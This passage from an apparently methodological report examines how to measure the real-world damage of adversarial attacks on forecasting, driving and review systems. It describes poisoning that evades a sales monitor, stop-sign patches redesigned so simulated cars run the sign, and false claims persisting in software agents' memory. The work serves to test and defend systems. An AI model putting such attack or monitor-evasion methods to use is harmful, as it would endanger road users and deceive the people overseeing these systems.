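In the Walmart simulation, the shop always ordered the forecast amount. When a missing unit costs five times as much as an unsold one, a sensible shop orders more than the forecast, enough to cover demand on five days out of six. An attack test should use the business's actual ordering rule, because extra stock may reduce the attack's effect.

*Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) reports a much larger mismatch, found by replaying 20,330 real orders to a company that supplies spare parts for fleets of equipment. An order counted as filled only if every part in it was available. Across 38 forecasting methods, the more accurate ones tended to give worse service (rank correlation −0.555). The most accurate method filled 56% of orders. Croston's method, a standard choice for sporadic demand, had more than four times the error but filled 86%, with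 about one and a half times as much stock.

Most parts have no demand in most months, so a forecast close to zero is usually nearly right but leaves the shelf empty when an order comes. But on ordinary retail data, where months without sales were rarer, more accurate forecasts came with better service. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety stock that minimised its own cost, the correlation weakened to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant.

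They tested no attack, but in one experiment they multiplied one model's forecasts by 0.75. This improved its error score from 0.945 to 0.859, but among months with demand, the share in which stock covered all of it fell from 64% to 59%. An attacker who made the same change would worsen service, and someone monitoring only accuracy would see an improvement.

Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, designed an attack aimed directly at a stock decision. A supermarket forecasts weekend sales of a product from its daily records and orders the amount with the highest expected profit. An insider falsifies the records for the three weeks before the decision. The model learns from each day's sales, so this is a poisoning attack. The attack cut the optimal stock from 136 units to 116. Naveiro describes the goal as a cut of at least 20%, but this cut is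 only about 15%.

The supermarket also had a monitor that raised an alarm when recent sales fitted the model badly. Naveiro first looked for false records that would fit the model well. The records he found lowered weekend sales gradually, so the model adapted to them and the monitor raised no alarm. He also looked for the smallest total change that would produce the same stock level, and the monitor would have detected that change. A test that limited the size of the changes, as many attack tests do, would therefore have overstated the monitor's effectiveness. The attacker knew the model, the monitor and the supermarket's costs, so this is close to a worst case.

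The order drops from 136 to 116 units, but Naveiro does not report what this change cost at the true demand. Suppose each unit costs €6, sells for €10 and brings in €4 if left over. If customers want 150 units, the smaller order loses 20 sales and €80 of profit. If they want only 110, the smaller order leaves 6 units over instead of 26 and saves €40. The evaluator has to replay many weekends to find the average damage.

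### What a replay test cannot show

A replay keeps the recorded sales fixed, but in a real attack the supermarket's records would change, because a shop with 116 units cannot sell more than 116. The model would then be trained on these lower sales, and the supermarket might keep ordering too little after the insider had stopped. For the same reason, old sales records can understate demand on days when the shop sold out. Records of what customers ordered, such as those Chin and colleagues used, largely avoid this problem.

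A replay can carry some quantities forward, such as the stock left after each order, if the evaluator calculates them instead of reading them from the log. Kortmann and Cramer ruled out one such carryover by requiring the plant's tank to be half full at the end of every day. A real plant might end a day under attack with an empty tank and have to produce at the next day's prices, however high.

It is safe to assume recorded prices for one factory, which is too small to move the German market much. The assumption is less safe if hundreds of factories buy the same falsified forecast and all move production to the same hour. The price in that hour would rise, and adding up the results of separate replays would leave out the increase.

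A replay of a full month of attacks could overstate the loss, because a plant manager might notice after a few days that the hours forecast to be cheap were repeatedly expensive and go back to constant production. The replay could also understate the loss, because the attacker might watch how the plant responded and choose the next day's changes accordingly.

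## Testing driving systems in closed loop

A replay test is often enough for a factory's electricity purchases, but a car's actions determine what its camera sees next. A car that brakes late for a stop sign reaches it sooner, so the software has fewer images left in which to recognise the sign. Researchers therefore test driving software in closed loop, in a simulator or on a real vehicle.

### What a driving test needs

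In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) say that a driving test has to include the attacked component, the rest of the driving software, the vehicle's physical limits (such as how hard it can brake) and a scenario. In a conventional design, a detector finds objects in each camera image, a tracker links these detections over time, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. The scenario specifies a speed, a road layout and an outcome that counts as harm, such as a collision or a crossed stop line.

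Physical limits determine when an error matters. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The table uses the study's two braking rates, a maximum of 6 m/s² and a gentler 3.4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance at 6 m/s² | Distance at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

If an attack hides a stop sign from the detector until a car travelling at 35 mph is 15 m away, the car will cross the stop line even if the detector works perfectly after that. Hiding the sign only within the last 15 m has no effect if the car has already started to brake.

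Most early research tested only the detector. In *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving software, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) called the lack of whole-system tests an especially critical gap. They also built a prototype of PASS, an open-source platform that combines simulation with real vehicles. A shared platform is useful because collision rates are comparable only if they are measured in the same scenario and collisions are counted in the same way. In a demonstration, they attacked stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results for the detector often contradicted those for the car.

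### The stop-sign study

Wang had worked on that survey, and the 2023 study measured the gap directly. It tested published attacks that print a pattern on a stop sign to keep a detector from recognising it. For each of four detectors, the researchers chose the most effective attack they could find. The chosen attacks were RP2, SIB and FTE. None of the attacks' inventors could supply the source code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed SIB signs from images its inventors had shared. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, close to the original's 63.5%.

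They printed the signs at full size and filmed them with a phone on sunny days, following the path a car would take from 45 m to 4 m away. They divided this path into nine distance ranges and calculated how often each detector recognised the sign in each, using at least 400 frames every time.

The researchers ran the driving tests in SVL, a simulator for autonomous cars. The simulator supplied the sign's true position as a detection, which the researchers deleted at random at the rate they had measured for that distance. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of the frames filmed at a given distance, the simulated car had a 60% chance of missing it in each frame at that distance. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers ran every combination 10 times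 at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, from varying starting positions.

None of the attacked cars crossed the stop line. The attack success rates in the table count model errors, meaning frames in which the detector misses the sign. Wang and colleagues do not report the clean column, but it follows from their published detection rates for an unaltered sign, averaged over the nine ranges in the same way.

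| Attack | Detector | Frames missed under attack | Frames missed with a clean sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

In the clean column, YOLO v2 never recognised an ordinary sign from more than 20 m away, so any attack counted as fully successful at the five most distant ranges, even if it had no effect. The attack itself accounts for about five points of RP2's 71.2%. Part of the gap between the detector and car results would therefore have disappeared if the detector test had included a control run.

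### Why the cars still stopped

The rest of the gap comes from the tracker and the braking distance. With Apollo's settings, the tracker starts a track for a sign after four detections in a row and deletes it only after six misses in a row. To make the car run the sign, an attacker has to prevent the track from forming, or get it deleted, before the car reaches its braking distance.

SIB failed to prevent a car using YOLO v3 from stopping in time. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m, the detector still recognised the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. If each frame independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of missing six particular frames in a row is less than one in a million. The attack worked much better beyond 20 m, but the car could still stop in time by braking once it was closer.

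The null result covers somewhat fewer cases than the main results suggest. Those results list no violations at any speed, with or without an attack. A later comparison omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues explain that they included only cases in which the unattacked car never crossed the line, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. The detection rates support this explanation, at least for YOLO v2 at 35 mph, because a car that needs 20 m to stop cannot rely on a detector that detects nothing beyond 20 m. In such cases the test provides little evidence about the attack, since the car would have run the sign anyway.

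Ten runs without a violation are also consistent with a true violation rate of up to 26%, by the bound for zero failures given earlier. More simulated runs would narrow this range, but they would reuse the same videos of the same printed signs.

### Designing the attack for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, which they call SysAdv. An attacker creates a printed pattern by optimising it on many images of the sign at different sizes. Earlier attackers had picked those sizes evenly from some range. A moving car does not see them evenly. If a sign of width *L* is at distance *D* from a camera with focal length *f*, its width in the image is

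*s* = *Lf*/*D*

At constant speed, the car spends the same time on every metre of road. Each metre changes the sign's size in the image less when the sign is far away, so more frames show it at small sizes than at large ones. The number of frames at size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², so a sign 50 pixels wide appears about four times as often as one 100 pixels wide. SysAdv picks its sizes in these proportions.

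It also leaves out distances that cannot affect the outcome. The useful range runs from the braking distance to roughly where the detector starts to recognise a clean sign. Concentrating on part of the range makes the optimisation easier. In a separate simulation, RP2 hid the sign in an average of 70.5% of frames when optimised for small images only, and in 51.9% when optimised for the full range of sizes. Optimising for the full range worked far better within 5 m, where it is too late to stop.

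The researchers printed and filmed the new signs and repeated the driving test. The original attacks had caused no violations in any of the cases shown, but the results do not cover every case.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed between those distances, original and redesigned | Violations at 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 33.1%, 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 33.8%, 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
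| FTE, YOLO v5 | 26.6%, 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average, but only when both changes were made. With realistic sizes alone, the average rate was about 20%, and with the restricted range alone it was about 28%.

The lowest violation rate, 10%, came at 25 mph. A car at that speed needs only 10 m to stop, and the redesigned FTE sign fooled YOLO v5 in just 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 m, so the car stopped every time. The researchers had to alter the pattern again to get one violation in ten runs. Slower driving protected the car because it could still stop after detecting the sign at close range, where these attacks are weakest.

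This experiment supports two conclusions. An existing attack's high success rate against the detector can greatly overstate its effect on a car. A car that withstands every existing attack may still fail against a new one, because the existing attacks weren't designed to make the car fail. Shen and colleagues recall that a 2017 paper concluded that nobody needed to worry about such attacks on object detectors in autonomous vehicles, and that two other papers demonstrated successful attacks in the physical world in 2018.

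Wang and colleagues saw violations even with an existing attack when the car braked more gently. They ran the original FTE sign against YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and both braking rates. The car still committed no violations at 6 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² it did so in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. Some of these violations might have occurred without an attack, because YOLO v5 missed a clean sign in about half of all frames between 30 and 35 m, and the paper lists no clean runs for these settings.

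The results for pedestrians were worse. A T-shirt pattern designed only to fool detectors led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and in 82% after the redesign. The conclusion that published attacks do not affect the car holds only for the study's stop-sign tests with hard braking.

### How errors spread through driving software

Testing every sensor attack in every scenario in closed loop would take too long, so it helps to work out in advance which errors could affect the vehicle's driving. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, does this with a diagram called a System Error Propagation Graph. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested robot controllers.) The graph links a physical attack to an error in one component, then to errors in later components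 and finally to an event such as a collision, with a condition on each link. Unlike the attack graphs discussed earlier, it assigns no likelihoods.

In one example, an attacker fires laser pulses at a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, to create a vehicle that isn't there. The direct way to make the car brake hard is to make this false vehicle appear very close, but this is mostly impractical because current equipment struggles to fake an object within 5 m. The attacker can instead create a moving false vehicle further away and maintain it over many frames. The tracker then treats it as a real vehicle, the prediction software extends its path towards the car, and the planner brakes because a collision appears imminent.

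A tracker can also make an attack easier. Zhang and colleagues showed this on recorded driving data by changing the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and dropped the car's track. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the system had no prediction for a vehicle right beside it. A test that scored the detector only on finding objects in the right place would have recorded almost no error. The experiment had no planner or moving vehicle, so it doesn't show that a car would crash.

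The survey's main lesson for choosing scenarios is that some errors affect driving directly, while others cause harm only in particular situations. A car that fails to detect an obstacle right in front of it is likely to crash almost anywhere. The harm from a missed traffic sign, a late detection or a wrong prediction depends on the surroundings. A car whose map already marks a stop sign could stop without detecting the sign. A half-second delay may not matter behind a car moving at the same speed, but it could cause a crash if that car has stopped. An evaluator who reports a violation rate should therefore also report how common the scenario is, or how easily an attacker could create it.

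Simplified software can also distort the result, because researchers who connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor themselves usually leave out the rules that determine when a prediction model runs. Apollo, for example, uses the prediction model attacked in earlier research only when another vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It may also skip prediction for an object that isn't moving fast enough. One published attack relies on the system predicting a path for a parked car, which Apollo would not do.

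Tests also often leave out redundant sensors. Of the 59 attacks in the survey that target object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only four on systems that combine several sensors. An attack that removes a vehicle from the lidar data may have no effect if the camera still detects the vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues asked 15 specialists to check graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53% found the treatment of uncertainty sufficient.

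### Driving scores and what they hide

The survey covers driving software with separate components. Some newer systems use one neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and braking. These systems produce no intermediate list of detected objects to check, so closed-loop testing is even more important for them.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra et al., 2026) tested the driving systems Transfuser and Interfuser against three camera attacks in the CARLA simulator. One imitates sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture, another imitates electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, and the third inserts false objects through small changes to the pixels. The attacker had no access to the driving model. All other sensors kept working normally, but this redundancy evidently did not protect the two systems, and the driving score fell by as much as 99%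 in the worst case.

The researchers report that intermittent attacks were also enough to cause catastrophic failures. The simulator ran at 20 steps per second, and in some tests they blurred only every fourth or eleventh step. The tracker in the stop-sign study would have ignored a single missed frame in every eleven.

The driving score comes from the rules of a public CARLA competition and has two parts. Route completion, *R*, is the percentage of the route the car covers before it gets stuck or runs out of time. The infraction penalty, *P*, starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed number:

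- 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian
- 0.6 for hitting a vehicle
- 0.65 for hitting a fixed object
- 0.7 for running a red light
- 0.8 for running a stop sign

The driving score is *R* × *P*. Very different drives can have nearly the same score:

| What the car does | *R* | *P* | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the route after hitting one pedestrian | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Finishes the route after running three stop signs | 100 | 0.51 | 51 |
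| Stops halfway and hits nothing | 50 | 1 | 50 |

A fall of 99% is just as ambiguous. A car that froze a few metres after the start would score close to zero, as would one that finished the route after hitting seven pedestrians. An operator would respond to these two failures very differently.

Because the penalties are multiplied, each additional collision also lowers the score by less. On a completed route, hitting the first pedestrian lowers the score by 50 points, and hitting the fifth lowers it by about 3. An attack on a car that already drives badly will therefore seem mild, and could even seem helpful. Suppose that without an attack, the car finishes the route but hits a pedestrian and a vehicle, for a score of 30. If an attack makes the car stop after 40% of the route, before it hits anything, the score rises to 40.

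Sahu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also reporting route completion, the penalty and the distance from the centre of the lane, with infraction details in a supplement. Evaluators should also report the number of each type of infraction and the distance driven, since a car that stops early has fewer chances to hit something. The 99% figure comes from a test on one 1,130 m route through dense traffic. This test is enough to show that the systems can fail badly, but not to estimate how they would perform elsewhere.

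### Driving models that reason in words

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models take camera images and a written instruction, produce a short explanation of what the car should do, and then output a path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested whether typing errors in the instruction could disturb the driving. They changed capitalization, scrambled words and altered characters, but left the images unchanged and tried to preserve the instruction's meaning.

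The study's replay test applied up to 100 corrupted versions of the instruction to each of 195 recorded samples and counted a success if any version worked. Its closed-loop test used 50 clips in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator and corrupted the instruction at random at every step, without searching for a harmful version.

| Model | Explanation changed, replay | Path worsened, replay | Path worsened, closed loop |
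|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo1 | 84% | 34% | 72% |
| Alpamayo1.5 | 42% | 12% | 48% |

The closed-loop attacks disrupted the path more often, even though the attacker no longer used the search. This is plausible, because small deviations can accumulate when each one changes the next image. But the two tests also define success differently. The replay test compares predicted paths with the recorded one. In the closed-loop test, an attack succeeds if, over some stretch of the drive, the attacked car was further from the recorded position than the clean car was, by more than a set margin. A long drive has many such stretches, so it gives the attack more chances to succeed. The simulator also varies from run to run. Comparing a second clean run with the first in the same way would show how often chance alone produces a success.

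The 72% figure for Alpamayo1 is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share that caused a crash. Runs with successful attacks had about three or four more collisions in total than the clean runs of the same clips. If 36 of the 50 clips count as successes, roughly one success in ten added a collision. That rate would be alarming on a public road, but it is much lower than 72%, and the estimate is rough because there were so few collisions.

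Alpamayo1's explanations were a poor guide to its driving in the replay test. Attacks changed the explanation in 84% of cases, and in those cases the collision rate was slightly lower than without the attack (7.7% instead of 8.6%). When attacks worsened the path, the collision rate rose from about 10% to 16%. An evaluator who scored only the explanation would have misjudged the danger.

Alpamayo1.5 often left the road even in clean runs, and some attacks made it do so less often. Teymoorianfard and colleagues sensibly warn against reading this as an improvement, because the attack may have prevented one kind of failure by causing another. Evaluators should still keep these cases. But when the car fails this often without an attack, the comparison has little power to show harm, and evaluators should either say so or choose clips that the car can complete when it isn't attacked.

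### Tests on physical vehicles

Tests on real hardware reveal effects that a simulator may leave out. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on small research vehicles that follow a track at 1 to 2 m/s using one camera. They ran 10 trials per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack. They also ran trials without an attack and sham trials that went through the attack procedure without changing anything.

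The researchers measured how far the steering command moved from its average in normal driving, on the vehicle's own scale, and how much the attack slowed the software.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model's output before it reaches the motors | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Projected gradient descent on each image | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Projecting false lane lines onto the floor | 0.27 | 4.0% |
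| Dropping camera frames | Below 0.1 | 74.8% |

The researchers computed the projected gradient descent attack on the vehicle's own processor, which increased the processing time per frame by 3,360%. The vehicle was therefore steering with images that were both altered and out of date, and the 0.42 doesn't separate the two effects. Running the same calculations without changing the image would show the effect of the delay alone. An attacker who computed the changes elsewhere might cause less disruption.

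Nguyen and colleagues cite the stop-sign study as a reason to test complete systems on hardware, but they still measure a command inside the vehicle and do not report how often the car left the track. A car's steering also departs from its average when it takes a bend on a normal lap, so a deviation of 0.27 means little until one subtracts the deviation of an unattacked car on the same stretch. Most of the attacks require the attacker to have already broken into the vehicle's software, and only the projector attack works from outside.

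The low speed also limits the results. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle braking hard from 2 m/s could stop in about a third of a metre, while a car at 35 mph needs 60 times that distance. The mechanism that determined the stop-sign study's results therefore has little effect at this speed. These vehicles are better suited to finding delays and overloaded processors than to estimating collisions. The stop-sign study didn't include commercial cars such as Teslas either, which Wang and colleagues list as an important direction for later work.

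### Checking the simulator

A simulator can inaccurately reproduce the images, the vehicle or the timing of the software, and each type of error needs its own check.

For images, the evaluator can compare the detector's results on simulated and filmed scenes at the same distances. In the stop-sign study, YOLO v2 recognised one version of the attacked RP2 sign in about 41% of fully simulated frames between 20 and 25 m, but in real video it did not recognise even a clean sign at that distance. The simulated camera may have had a different lens or resolution from the phone used for filming, but a braking test using the simulated frames would still have given the car several metres of extra warning. The study avoided this error by using the filmed detection rates in the simulator.

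That solution treats every frame as an independent draw, but in real video, glare or a bad angle can hide a sign for many frames in a row. If the detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance of missing six particular frames in a row is under 5%. If the misses come in long streaks, that chance could be far higher, and the tracker would lose the sign more often. Detections would also come in streaks, which would help the tracker find the sign, so the overall effect could go either way. The evaluator can test which effect is larger by inserting whole stretches of filmed results in their original order.

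A few braking tests on a closed track would show whether the vehicle's real stopping distance matches the simulated one and how long the software takes to react. Repeating some of the simulated scenarios on the track is the best way to check the outcome. Each repeated scenario should include a clean run, and the evaluator should record where the car stops as well as whether it crosses the line. If the simulated car stops 3 m before the line and the real one stops 10 cm before it, both pass, but the simulator underestimates the braking distance by almost 3 m.

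Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which results from the SVL simulator agreed closely with physical tests. They also acknowledge that they had not shown the effect of their attacks on a real driving system. The earlier agreement is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence for how the simulator represents roads and vehicles than for how it represents a new printed pattern.

When a real test is impossible, the evaluator can vary the uncertain settings and see whether the conclusion holds. In the stop-sign study, changing the braking rate and the tracker raised the violation rate of one attack from zero to 50%. When a result depends so strongly on two settings, the evaluator should report their values both in the test and in the car the conclusions are meant to apply to.

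A simulator error generally matters more if it affects only the attacked runs. If the simulated brakes are slightly weak in every run, much of the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts the clean result from the attacked one, unless the weak braking lets the car cross the line in only one of them. An error in how the simulator draws the attacker's pattern does not cancel, because the clean runs don't contain the pattern. The attacked object is therefore the most important thing to build and film.

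## Measuring damage that outlasts the model's recovery

A stop-sign test can end once the car has stopped or crossed the line, but a test of a review office has no such natural end. If an attack floods the office with false alerts, the queue remains after the attack stops, and people keep waiting even though the model is working normally again. An evaluator who stops measuring when the model recovers misses the later damage, which can be most of the total.

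### A five-day attack and a 50-day backlog

Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases a day and the model normally sends them 90, so they finish each day with no backlog. An attack then makes the model send 190 cases a day for five days. On day six, the attack is over and the model goes back to sending 90.

Each day of the attack adds 90 cases to the backlog, which peaks at 450. After that, the reviewers have time for only ten old cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes 45 more days. The table counts one case-day for each case still waiting at the end of a day.

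| Day | Cases sent | Backlog at end of day | Case-days so far | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 90 | 90 | 1% |
| 2 | 190 | 180 | 270 | 2% |
| 3 | 190 | 270 | 540 | 5% |
| 4 | 190 | 360 | 900 | 8% |
| 5 | 190 | 450 | 1,350 | 12% |
| 6 | 90 | 440 | 1,790 | 16% |
| 10 | 90 | 400 | 3,450 | 31% |
| 20 | 90 | 300 | 6,900 | 61% |
| 30 | 90 | 200 | 9,350 | 83% |
| 40 | 90 | 100 | 10,800 | 96% |
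| 50 | 90 | 0 | 11,250 | 100% |

Of the 11,250 case-days of delay, 9,900 (88%) come after the model recovers. A test that stops on day five measures only 12% of the damage, and a month-long test still misses a sixth. Over the 50 days, 5,000 cases pass through the office with an average delay of 2.25 days, and 4,050 of them arrive after the attack has ended.

If the backlog grows by *g* cases a day during an attack of *T* days and shrinks by *s* cases a day afterwards, it takes *gT*/*s* days to clear. The share of the damage that comes after the attack is roughly *g*/(*g* + *s*), or 90% in this example (88% if the backlog is counted at the end of each day). The length of the attack doesn't affect this share, but it has a large effect on the total. In a ten-day attack, the backlog would peak at 900 cases, take 90 days to clear and total 45,000 case-days, four times as many as in the five-day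 attack.

Spare capacity matters just as much. If the model normally sent 80 cases a day and the attack still added 100, the backlog would peak at 400 and clear in 20 days, for a total of 5,000 case-days. These figures assume that reviewers work as fast and as well under pressure as before.

### Resilience curves and recovery times

Engineers plot this damage as a resilience curve, which shows performance before, during and after a disruption. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the idea to 2003 work by Bruneau and colleagues on how communities withstand earthquakes. In the original version, performance drops at once and then climbs back, so the loss forms a triangle. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends the name "performance curve" because the vertical axis usually shows performance,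 not resilience.

*Causal resilience curves* (2023), which concerns disruptions to metro services, lists the usual ways of describing such a curve. Three of them are useful for attack tests:

- The degradation time runs from the start of the disruption to the lowest point of the curve.
- The recovery time runs from the lowest point to full or partial restoration.
- The area of lost performance is the area between the actual curve and a reference curve.

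In the backlog example, where a longer queue means lower performance, the degradation time is 5 days, the recovery time is 45 days and the lost area is 11,250 case-days.

An attack test has a control run, which is a better reference than the level before the disruption, the one many studies use. If *D*(*t*) is the loss in the attacked run at time *t* minus the loss in the control run at the same time, the total damage is the integral of *D*(*t*) from the start of the attack until the outcome recovers.

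To compare the model with the outcome, the evaluator should count both recovery times from the start of the attack. The model recovery time *t*ₘ is when the model's error returns to its level in the control run and stays there. The outcome recovery time *t*ₒ is the same for the outcome. Two further measures follow:

Lag = *t*ₒ − *t*ₘ

Share after model recovery = (damage between *t*ₘ and *t*ₒ) / (total damage up to *t*ₒ)

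In the example, *t*ₘ is 5 days and *t*ₒ is 50, so the lag is 45 days and the share is 88%. Both measures are this report's own rather than established ones, although a traffic study described below defines a similar lag between traffic and drivers' trust.

The share can mislead when the system catches up on lost work. A factory that loses 100 units of output during an attack and makes up 60 of them later has lost 40 units overall, and the formula gives a share of −150%. It is clearer to report the initial loss and the amount made up later separately.

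### Recording both on one clock

For each hour or day of both runs, the evaluator should record whether the attack is active, the model's error, the outcome and the contents of anything the system stores, such as a queue or a training set. The stored contents usually explain why the damage outlasts the model's recovery. In the backlog example, they show why people are still waiting on day 30 although the model has made no unusual errors for 25 days.

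The time step should be shorter than the attack. *RetryGuard* (Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2025) points out that monitoring tools for cloud services often add up usage over long intervals, which makes sudden changes hard to see. An attack of a few seconds might not show up in a five-minute average.

The evaluator also needs a rule for "returns and stays there", because a noisy outcome can reach its control level by chance and move away again. For example, the rule could require the backlog to stay within ten cases of the control run for seven consecutive days. It's best to set the rule before the test, since a looser one makes every system look quicker to recover.

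The evaluator observes the runs until the outcome meets the rule. If this takes too long or costs too much, the evaluator can set a limit and report the remaining runs as "not recovered by day 200". Dropping those runs would bias the result towards fast recoveries. If 15 of 20 runs recover in about 40 days and the other five never do, "about 40 days" describes only the 15 that recovered. The evaluator should calculate the recovery time for each pair of runs and report the median with the number that did not recover. A curve averaged over all the runs doesn't give a typical recovery time, because a few slow runs can keep it away from the control level.

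### Four kinds of lasting damage

A backlog eventually clears, but some other losses never do. Each kind of lasting damage needs its own measure and its own stopping point.

| Kind of damage | Measure | When to stop observing |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog that clears | Case-days above the control run | When the backlog stays at its control level |
| Loss that nobody can reverse | Total loss minus the control run's total, after any recoveries | When late losses and refunds have arrived |
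| Corrupted records used for retraining | Extra loss from a model trained on the attacked run's records | When the records have left the training data |
| Changed behaviour | Difference in how often people follow the system's advice | When behaviour matches the control run |

A backlog that creates new work may not clear by itself. Suppose customers who hear nothing submit their case again, and each duplicate takes as long to review as an original. If 450 cases are waiting, ten duplicates a day, from about 2% of the waiting customers, would use up all the reviewers' spare time. With more than ten a day, the backlog would keep growing even though the model had fully recovered.

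*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines a metastable failure as a temporary failure whose effect persists after its cause has gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes an example. Many programs resend a request that gets no answer in time, and the repeats can keep a server overloaded after ordinary demand has fallen back below its capacity. Metastable failures are rare, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 of them at 11 organisations, in which repeated requests were the most common reason that the failure continued.

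An evaluator should therefore check whether the backlog falls once the attack stops. If it doesn't, they should report how much work the operator must do to clear it, such as adding reviewers or deleting duplicates.

Case-days can also hide the worst waits. If the office works through cases in order, a case that arrives when more than 300 are waiting will wait over three days. In the example, the backlog is above 300 from the end of day 4 to the end of day 19, almost entirely after the attack. If the cases were patients whose condition worsened after three days of waiting, some of the harm would be permanent even after the backlog cleared.

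**Irreversible losses.** The bank in the earlier examples might go back to losing its normal $50,000 a week as soon as an attack ends, but the additional $100,000 the thieves took is still gone. The evaluator should report both the outcome recovery time and the money that was never recovered, because a recovery time of one week could suggest that the damage was undone.

The area measure does not suit a running total of this kind. On a plot of all the money lost so far, the attacked run stays $100,000 above the control run permanently, so adding up the gap each week would count the same theft every week. The evaluator should add up each week's new loss instead. Refunds and fraud reports can arrive much later, so the evaluator should keep observing until most claims have been settled.

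**Corrupted records.** *SAGE* (2026) notes that poisoning can affect a model for a long time. An evasion attack can have the same effect if the system later retrains on its own decisions. A bank that retrains every month on the past twelve months of payments would include the records of a five-day attack in the training data of twelve successive models. Five days are only about 1.4% of a year's records, but if the thieves used a new method, those records may contain the only examples of it, all labelled honest, and the next model could learn to let that method through.

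To measure the effect, the evaluator can train the next model twice, once on the records from the attacked run and once on those from the control run. Both models then make decisions on the same new cases without any attack, and the difference in their losses is the damage that retraining passed on. Training a third model after the operator has tried to remove the bad records shows how well the clean-up worked. *SAGE* proposes a clean-up method that compares training records with a set of verified examples.

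The damage may be barely visible after a single retraining. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies a model that trains on its own outputs while an attacker uses only public feedback, such as votes, to try to move it gradually away from its users' preferences. Each version might look acceptable next to the one before it, so the evaluator should compare every version with the control run's model from the same date.

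Systems that keep a memory between tasks can suffer the same kind of damage without being retrained. In one run in *The Show-Up Attack* (2026), false claims stayed in the memory of a group of software agents, and the attack's success rate peaked about 17 tasks after the attacker had stopped.

People who have received bad advice may ignore good advice later. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) simulated this on a standard test network with 24 junctions and 76 road links. Drivers chose routes using their own experience and a navigation service, and relied on the service more when they trusted it. A day of bad guidance affected their trust five times as much as a day of good guidance. From day 51 to day 100, an attacker made routes through ten central links look faster than they were.

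The strongest attack, which showed a travel time of zero on those routes, would have raised total travel time by 65% if drivers had kept trusting the service. Because they stopped, the increase averaged 5.6%, although it peaked at about 54%. When the attack ended, traffic returned to normal immediately, but trust took about 77 days to get back to 95% of its earlier level. Ka and Ukkusuri call the difference between the two recovery times a hidden vulnerability window.

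Traffic was normal during the 77 days, so the loss of trust did not itself cause delays. It would cause them only if drivers needed guidance during that time, for instance because of an accident. An evaluator could measure this effect by closing the same road in the attacked run and the control run 30 days after the attack and comparing the delays. Counting how many drivers follow the guidance would show whether trust was still low, but not how much delay that caused.

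A weaker attack understated travel times on the targeted routes by 30%. The errors were too small for drivers to lose trust, so they kept following the guidance, and travel time averaged about 6.0% above normal. The weaker attack therefore did slightly more damage than the strongest one while it lasted, but the damage did not continue after it ended.

The length of the window depends heavily on the trust settings, which Ka and Ukkusuri chose as illustrations and did not estimate from real drivers. In a somewhat weaker attack, recovery took 38 days when bad guidance counted as much as good, and 88 days when it counted 15 times as much. The length also depends on the 95% threshold. By their formula, trust takes about 60 days to reach 80% of its full level after a very long attack, and about 89 days to reach 95%.

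### Following a grid agent through an attack

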